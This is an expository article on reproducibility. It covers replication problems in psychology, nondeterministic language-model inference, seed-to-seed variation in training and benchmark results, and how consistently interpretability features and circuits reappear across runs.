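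Weak theories are harder to test because a successful experiment gives them less support. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) observed that greater statistical power makes tests harder for theories to pass in physics but easier in "soft" psychology. A physical theory predicts a number, so a more precise experiment is more likely to expose an error in it. Many psychological theories predict only that two things are associated, or that one group will score higher than another. Since few differences between groups are exactly zero, a large enough study will usually find one, and a wrong theory has a fair chance of predicting its direction. Larger samples can therefore make a result easier to replicate without making the theory behind it more likely to be true.

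Effects in social psychology are often small. Broers (2021) cites a summary of more than 25,000 studies in which about half the effects were correlations of around 0.20 and roughly 30% were around 0.10. A strong theory also affects what scientists do when results conflict. Hedges points out that physicists who find a modest inconsistency usually look for a fault in the experiments before they consider a new theory, but that theory in the social sciences often isn't strong enough to guide researchers in this way.

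The argument from incentives is that scientists check each other more when they need each other's methods. According to *Physics fraud compared to fraud and junk science* (2026), physicists follow up an interesting finding by first repeating the experiment, and get upset if they can't. A political scientist is more likely to look for new data, and a psychologist to design a new experiment, so an error can survive for years. Fanelli and Glänzel compare two cases of fraud that fit this account. Other scientists noticed the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön's duplicated graphs in less than a year, while the social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data over a career of 20 years. Two cases can't establish a pattern. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also note that the financial rewards for misconduct are lower in psychology than in chemistry or engineering.

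### Whether complexity lies behind the other causes

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that low power and selective publication are partly consequences of complexity, so they may not be rival explanations. If effects in complex systems are weak, a sample that would be large enough in another field is too small. A researcher needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1.

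Complexity probably explains why studying people is expensive, but it doesn't force anyone to run a study with 85 people when 780 are needed, or to leave negative results unpublished. Researchers, funders and journals can change both practices.

The argument also implies that fields that study whole organisations and societies should have the lowest replication rates, since their subjects are the most complex. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that sociology and political science have had no replication crisis like psychology's. They suggest that researchers in these fields expect results to change with place and time, and so are less alarmed when they do. They also mention that these researchers run fewer experiments, which have been the main target of replication projects, and use shared public data more. But in SCORE, findings in sociology replicated about as often as those in psychology.

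## What stays the same when a large network is run or trained again

Researchers can copy a trained network exactly, so experiments on it should avoid most of the problems that make experiments on mice and people hard to repeat. The same weights can still give different answers to the same question, even when the software makes no random choices. Training a new network from the same recipe adds more variation, and how much depends heavily on what the researcher measures.

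### Running the same weights again

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With greedy decoding, the program around the model always takes the most probable next token, so in theory a second run gives exactly the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains this with a toy computer that keeps three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the toy computer stores as 1250. Real computers keep more digits, but rounding still makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions:

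$$\left(10^{20} + (-10^{20})\right) + 1 = 1, \qquad \left(10^{20} + 1\right) + (-10^{20}) = 0$$

In the second sum, the 1 is too small to change $10^{20}$. A large network adds up thousands of products for each neuron, so adding them in a different order usually changes the last few digits of the activations.

The order of additions can change for more than one reason. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel, and a common explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and its engineers got bit-for-bit identical results when they multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. They say the calculations a language model needs to produce text typically don't depend on which part finishes first.

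They blame the server's workload instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. The software splits up the additions in whatever way is fastest for that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. If one request arrives alone, two processors share its numbers and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If four requests arrive together, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers one after another, as $((a+b)+c)+d$. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the same moment. This hidden condition is like the humidity in a chemistry laboratory, except that engineers can find and remove it.

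Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Since a model's output becomes part of its next input, one changed token can alter everything after it. When the engineers switched to code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, so the number of parameters can't be what made the earlier outputs differ.

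### How far rounding can move a result

The differences can be large enough to affect a published score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes. On the AIME'24 mathematics competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The length of its answers typically had a standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that doesn't write long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation in accuracy of only 1.71 points.

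These figures are for BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to save memory and time. With 32-bit numbers, the variation in AIME'24 accuracy fell to zero for both models.

Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In one of the team's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Near-ties are common in reasoning models, and a long answer gives them more chances to change the text. The AIME'24 figure also looks dramatic partly because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same reasoning model varied by about one point.

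The number format alone can also change a model's output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Runs in BF16, one of the two formats, always matched each other, but outputs matched across the two formats only 41% of the time.

### The cost of identical outputs

Fixing the order of additions makes a model slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a model with eight billion parameters took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally. With the order fixed, it took 55 seconds using a first version of the method and 42 seconds using an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted the approach. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar setting in vLLM, another such program.

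Later tests showed larger slowdowns on busy servers. The remedy slows every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the server's total output fell by 56% when one of eleven requests required a repeatable answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

The researchers' own system, CoRun, keeps the fast code but holds the batch size constant. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy entries while the model generates its answers. Outputs were identical in their tests, and the server handled 15 to 324% more work than with the earlier remedy. The guarantee holds only if the hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model among the GPUs all stay the same.

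The serving software can also make repeated runs differ, for example by splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that the whole system has to be repeatable, because making the arithmetic repeatable doesn't help if the software around it supplies a different input.

### Training again: the loss

Networks trained with different seeds have different weights, so researchers compare other things. The broadest is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token of a text:

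$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. When the loss falls by 0.01, the geometric mean of this probability rises by about 1%.

The loss varies very little between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained sets of five 300-million-parameter networks. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when they varied both the starting weights and the order of the data, 0.0076 when they varied only the starting weights, and 0.0072 when they varied only the order. If the two sources of variation were independent and additive, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five networks are too few to conclude much from this gap, but earlier work also found that a very small disturbance early in training is enough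 to produce most of the variation.

Training with the same random seed may not produce the same network twice. Thinking Machines Lab points out that training, unlike producing text, commonly includes an operation whose result can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. If this changes one digit early in training, two runs with the same seed may differ nearly as much as if they had used different seeds.

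### Training again: benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score models. The most thorough public study of how benchmark scores vary with the seed is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It covers 50 language models, 45 trained for the study and five that already existed, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models trained for the same number of steps on the same large collection of English text.

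Accuracy was generally consistent among networks of the same size. On four tasks where all the networks did better than guessing, the team flagged any network that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the fifty were flagged, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss had also jumped suddenly during training, which didn't happen with any other seed.

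Results for larger models are less reassuring. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly from seed to seed, and substantial variation remained when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights varied. The HellaSwag benchmark was relatively stable, and so was perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss.

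Averaging over benchmarks hides some of this variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model learns language better if it first trains on artificial sequences of symbols. With three seeds, the ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points across a group of tasks, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. On a test of grammar, however, the ordinary model's score varied by 1.6 points, and the effect of the extra training ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher who used only one seed could have found that the extra training harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on the seed.

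### Training again: individual answers

Two networks can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. A standard measure of whether they give the same answers is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. On a test with four answer options, all chosen equally often, $p_e$ is 25%. A kappa of 0.5 then means that the two networks agree on 62.5% of the questions.

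That is about the level van der Wal and colleagues found between fully trained networks that differed only in seed. Accuracy was steady across seeds because the disagreements largely cancelled out. Someone who tested a single network would learn rather little about whether "a model of this type" can answer a particular question.

Agreement was higher early in training. It peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, saw a similar rise and fall in the probabilities for the next token. They measured the gap between two networks' probabilities, $p$ and $q$, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

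$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The difference between two networks' predictions is zero when they agree on the probability of every token. Networks trained from different seeds began with similar predictions because an untrained network gives all tokens about the same probability. Their predictions soon became more alike, then diverged sharply, and those of larger networks slowly converged again. One likely reason for the early agreement is that language models first learn how common each word is, which doesn't depend on the seed. The networks also agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content.

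Trott (2025) also found, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, that one simple kind of component, which attends to the previous token, appears at about the same stage of training in every seed.

Tendencies that nobody trained for directly may vary more between training runs than ability does. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Researchers finetuned models on the same instructions with three seeds. For some biases, one seed produced a score near zero and another a much higher one. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied slightly less. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they suspect the tests are unreliable, partly because some contain few questions.

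### Separating test noise from run-to-run variation

A spread in scores can come from the networks or from the test. Suppose a network would answer 70% of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly, and a researcher tests it on 500 of them chosen at random. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about two percentage points. This is test noise, and it would be there even if every training run produced the same network.

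Now suppose many laboratories each train a network from the same recipe with their own seed and test it on their own 500 questions. The standard deviation of their scores is 3 points. Independent variances add, so the run-to-run variation is

$$\sqrt{3^2 - 2.05^2} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

With 5,000 questions each, the test noise would drop to about 0.65 points, but the scores would still have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points because more questions can't reduce the run-to-run variation. The laboratories would have to train more networks to reduce that variation, and averaging four networks' scores would bring it down to 1.1 points.

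Researchers usually give every network the same questions, which affects how much the scores should vary between networks. If either every network or no network answered each question correctly, all the scores would be identical, although a different set of 500 questions could move them all by two points. If instead each network had an independent 70% chance of answering each question correctly, scores on 500 questions would have a standard deviation of about two points. A clearly larger spread on a shared test suggests that some networks are better overall, rather than luckier on particular questions.

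Many published error bars include test noise but not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that found this problem in its own work. Its test had 1,000 questions, which implied an error of ±3.4 points. When the team retrained the model with new seeds, the variation from training was about twice as large. The team concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

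Training several large networks to measure the spread in their scores is expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating it from a single network, using how much the score varies between the last few saved versions. In the study of artificial sequences, this gave a standard deviation of 0.5 points, roughly in line with the differences between the study's three seeds. But the saved versions all share one seed, so they are unlikely to reveal whether some seeds lead to success at a task and others to failure.

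### Inputs unlike the training data

Networks trained with different seeds do sometimes behave differently, mostly on inputs that differ from the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their examples, networks that differed only in seed were trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

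In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, even though they were perfect on the lengths they were trained on.

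This could explain some of the sudden gains in ability that researchers have reported as models grow. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failing ones 5%, and a larger size raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one network at each size may well see the jump and conclude that the ability requires a certain size. In the experiment, the chance of success mostly rose gradually once the networks were wide enough or had a small minimum number of layers.

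Other researchers have argued that sudden gains are an illusion caused by all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an answer with one wrong digit as completely wrong. Zhao, Qin and colleagues still found the two groups when they repeated the analysis with a score that changes smoothly with the network's probabilities.

They found the same pattern in a language model with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies, reset each one's last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on a mix of news articles and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the right format. When questions made up 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.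 When questions made up more than 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. The copies shared most of their original weights, so the experiment may not show how much networks trained entirely from scratch would differ.

### What size does

Most of the evidence indicates that larger networks differ less from seed to seed, whereas they should differ more if adding components made experiments less repeatable. In Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's study, larger networks trained from different seeds became similar again faster late in training, while the smaller ones never did. When Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated their MMLU test with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 500 million, the group of copies that had scored close to zero at 10% disappeared.

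Self-averaging is a theoretical reason to expect wide networks to behave alike, because they have more neurons in each layer to average over. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas et al., 2023) compared networks of different widths. Early in training, wide networks had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. This agreement lasted throughout training on a simple image task, but on harder tasks, including language modelling, the networks diverged as training continued.

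They traced the drift to two effects. The output of a network of width $n$ with seed $s$, for an input $x$, can be written as

$$f_{n,s}(x) = f_\infty(x) + b_n(x) + \varepsilon_{n,s}(x), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_{n,s}) \propto \frac{1}{n}$$

where $f_\infty$ is the output of an ideal, infinitely wide network. The term $\varepsilon_{n,s}$ depends on the random starting weights. Doubling the width halves its variance, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. The term $b_n$ is the same for every seed and remains after averaging. Vyas and colleagues found that a group of narrow networks, averaged together, still did worse than one wide network. Extra width therefore makes networks more alike, but it also changes what they have in common.

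The loss follows a regular pattern as networks grow, which researchers call a scaling law. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare scaling laws to early laws of physics such as Boyle's law for gases, which summarised measurements well before anyone could derive them. The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

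$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the network and its training text became. With DeepMind's values of $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$, going from one billion to ten billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.19. That is over 20 times the standard deviation between seeds in the 300-million-parameter networks described earlier. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why researchers can see the law clearly even when they train only one network of each size.

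The law has held up better than the first estimate of its constants. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and repeated the fit. They got different constants, mainly in the term for training tokens, and said that DeepMind's error ranges were implausibly narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

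Even when a network's loss follows a smooth scaling law, a particular ability may not improve smoothly. On a counting task, Zhao, Qin and colleagues found ranges of network size in which larger networks did worse on average. In those ranges, fewer of the runs with different random seeds succeeded, although the successful networks kept getting better with size.

Larger networks can still differ from one training run to the next. The only two outliers in PolyPythias were among its largest networks, and models with 1.3 billion parameters still varied greatly on many benchmarks. Direct evidence is also limited to models much smaller than today's leading ones. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models with seven billion parameters, and the versions saved during training were never made public.

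### Repeatable runs and unrepeatable findings

Suppose a laboratory trains two designs with the same seed. Design A scores 71.2% and design B 70.4%, so the laboratory concludes that A is better and publishes its code, data and seed. Anyone who reruns the code on the same system gets the same scores, but with another seed, B might win. Xavier Bouthillier, César Laurent and Pascal Vincent made this point in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019). Fixing the seed makes the numbers repeatable but doesn't make the conclusion any more likely to hold for other seeds, datasets or settings.

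Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "inferential reproducibility" for whether different experiments support the same conclusion. He considers AI research comparatively reproducible when done properly, because researchers can copy code, data and models. But he notes that conclusions about which design works best often change when other researchers alter or extend the experiments. SCORE's social science papers showed a similar gap between reproducing published numbers and replicating a finding.

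Single seeds remain common because computing time is expensive. *SPICE* (2026), which describes a method for training one model across many machines, used one seed for each configuration and used its computing time to tune the settings instead. It cites a related study in which the loss of 134-million-parameter networks had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 over four seeds. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of up to 0.016. One run of each method is enough to show an improvement of 0.1 in the loss, but an improvement of 0.01 could easily be due to the seed.

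### Why outsiders can't train the leading models again

Nobody outside the companies that make the largest commercial models can repeat their training. The most obvious barrier is cost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so a test with ten seeds would cost more than $1 billion.

Even a laboratory with enough money couldn't repeat GPT-4's training, because OpenAI has kept the method secret. Its technical report gives no details of the model's size, training data or training method. A laboratory that guessed at these would be training a different kind of network, and if its results differed from GPT-4's, it couldn't tell whether the random seed or the guesses were responsible.

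Companies also withdraw old models, which prevents even a simple rerun unless they release the weights. In March 2023 OpenAI announced, with only a few days' notice, that it would shut off access to Codex, a model for writing code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that about a hundred academic papers had used it. OpenAI then agreed to let researchers keep using Codex through a special programme, so repeating those experiments required the company's permission.

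## Whether separately trained networks share the same internal parts

Two networks trained the same way but with different random seeds usually get similar scores, although they often answer individual questions differently. They might reach those scores by the same internal steps or by different ones. If the steps differ, an explanation of how one network copies a name might not hold for the other.

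### Features, circuits and universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 piece by piece, much as a biologist studies cells under a microscope. They proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a pattern in the activations that stands for one property of the input. In a layer of $n$ neurons with activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$, a feature is a direction, meaning a list of $n$ numbers $d_1,\dots,d_n$. Its strength for a given input is

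$$s = d_1a_1 + d_2a_2 + \dots + d_na_n$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one of the $d$'s is 1 and the rest are 0.

Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle. Researchers understood these well enough to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one. Other neurons are harder to describe, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues think training packs several features into the same neurons to save space, which they call superposition. This works as long as the features rarely occur together.

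A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a neuron detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its patch of the image with wheel detectors at the bottom.

The universality claim is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained for different tasks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four designs of image network, but called their evidence "anecdotal". They also pointed out that comparing activations can easily mislead, because different features can be highly correlated. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs.

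If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope that companies stop replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues compare the second case to studying anatomy in a world where every species has completely unrelated organs.

Researchers test the claim, or something close to it, in three ways:

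| Test | What stays the same | What a disagreement could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the analysis | The network | The method of analysis |
| Retraining with a new seed | The design, data and recipe | The seed or the method |
| Comparing designs | Sometimes only the task | The design, data, size, seed or method |

Getting the same result when repeating an analysis of one network doesn't show whether a retrained network would also give that result. But if a method gives two different answers for the same network, then different answers for two networks may not mean that the networks differ.

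### Repeating the analysis with sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, researchers can't simply read features off the neurons. The usual tool for separating them is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of a few features:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most of the strengths at zero. The $F$ directions form a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The weights of the network under study stay fixed, but the autoencoder starts from random values, so it has its own random seed.

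Two dictionaries list their features in different orders, so anyone comparing them has to match the features up. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how closely two directions agree by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, found the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average similarity. It paired them once by the directions that write to the output and once by the weights that read the input. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce. In a layer of 768 neurons, the closest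 of 32,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features, trained with different random seeds for Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared about 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

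Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but shouldn't be taken as the complete list of features the network uses.

The overlap depends heavily on the kind of dictionary. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added features and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder also gave more overlap than the type in their main experiments. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of only 15 features to sort the sentences a model writes while reasoning. They trained it with five seeds and found that, on average, 93.3% of the features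 matched (14 out of 15). But 15 features can only describe broad categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, so they give a much less detailed description than a dictionary of 131,000 features.

The results also depend on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports separate figures for features with any counterpart above 0.7 and for features that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Two features can point in nearly the same direction without having the same effect on the output, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing the effect too. In DINOv2, an image network, a larger share of matched pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

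### Unstable features in a stable region

A feature that does not reappear might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

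The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the model was different, the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule used only the output directions.

Individually, the unstable features mattered little. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The team removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for this difference in activity, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

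Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the space of activations in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with the directions

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

and another describes it with

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

No direction in the second set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the first, so the two dictionaries have no directions in common under the 0.7 rule, even though either set can describe every point in the region.

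Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause the instability by generating synthetic data with 100 known features. They placed 80 in general directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Dictionaries trained on these data recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team notes that this shows a possible cause but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has it.

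The shared region is also less striking because two regions of its size would overlap a good deal by chance. By the team's measure, the unstable features spanned the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. The team found better evidence that the region is specific by training a classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions. The classifier did almost as well on a new run as on the run it had learned from.

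Another comparison used an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Its dictionaries had far fewer stable features, but automatic explanations of its features could still score well. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, and checking whether the feature reappears can catch some mistakes.

### Repeating the search for a circuit

Circuits can be tested in a similar way, by running the search again on new examples. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that leads a model to expect a living thing after "The bridge was inspected by the" but an inanimate cause after "The bridge was flooded by the". They ran the model on the "flooded" sentence while replacing the signals along a chosen set of connections with those from the "inspected" sentence. If $m$ is the model's preference for living things,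 then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}{m_{\text{inspected}} - m_{\text{flooded}}}$$

A score of 1 means those connections restored the whole difference. For each of four models, the team kept the smallest set of connections that scored at least 0.85.

Repeating the search on three samples of sentences produced circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. The overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, so two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89. The circuits agreed much more closely than large dictionaries do, but all the sentences followed the same template.

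Changing the wording of a task makes circuits much less stable. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of four tasks, for example by switching from active to passive sentences or adding a third person. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit from each version also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. In one task, a model reads which object is in each of several boxes and must then name the object in a particular box. A circuit found with questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

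The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether they would work on each other's examples. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. For circuits of 100 connections, these medians correspond to about 62 and 70 shared connections.

A search can also return one circuit for two unrelated tasks. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and got a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. Someone who repeated the mixed search might well find the same circuit each time and wrongly conclude that the model handles both tasks with one mechanism.

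### Retraining with a new seed

The simplest way to compare retrained networks is neuron by neuron, and by this measure they have little in common. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other versions that consistently responded to the same inputs. Superposition makes this result hard to interpret, because two networks could contain the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

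Larger components agree better in some respects. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it processes the current one. Trott found that heads attending to the previous token form at about the same stage of training in every seed. He tracked how strongly the best such head in each Pythia model attended to the previous token over the course of training. The average correlation between these curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

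The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest models, the strongest head formed in layer 3 with some random seeds and in layer 4 with others, and a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't show whether they perform the same function.

He suggests that "the same circuit" can mean at least five things: that the parts have the same function, sit in the same position, develop at the same time, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. The induction circuit, which helps a model copy earlier text, is a promising candidate for universality because it meets several of these criteria. One attention head records which token came before each token. A later head uses this to find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Researchers have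 found this arrangement in models of many sizes.

Separately trained networks sometimes learn the same type of algorithm but differ in its details. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on a kind of abstract arithmetic. They could describe the whole family of circuits that the networks used, but which of these circuits a network learned, and in what order, depended on the random seed.

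### How much of a change is only run-to-run variation

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, to see what changed inside it, but they usually have only one fine-tuned copy. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the difference would also appear between two copies fine-tuned in the same way.

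Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of calling software functions, and repeated this with different random seeds. They used the same sparse autoencoders to identify features in every copy, then listed each copy's 10,000 strongest links between features in two layers, where linked features were those that tended to be active together. Fine-tuning replaced roughly 300 of the 10,000 links. But two fine-tuned copies also differed from each other in about 175 to 195 links, so a researcher who studied only one copy could easily mistake changes specific to its seed for general effects of fine-tuning.

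The total change was still clearly larger than the run-to-run variation, and the team found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the links only about as far from the original as its own reruns were from each other. A light round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also moved them no further than the run-to-run variation. Chen and colleagues conclude only that this measurement can't detect any change these two methods made.

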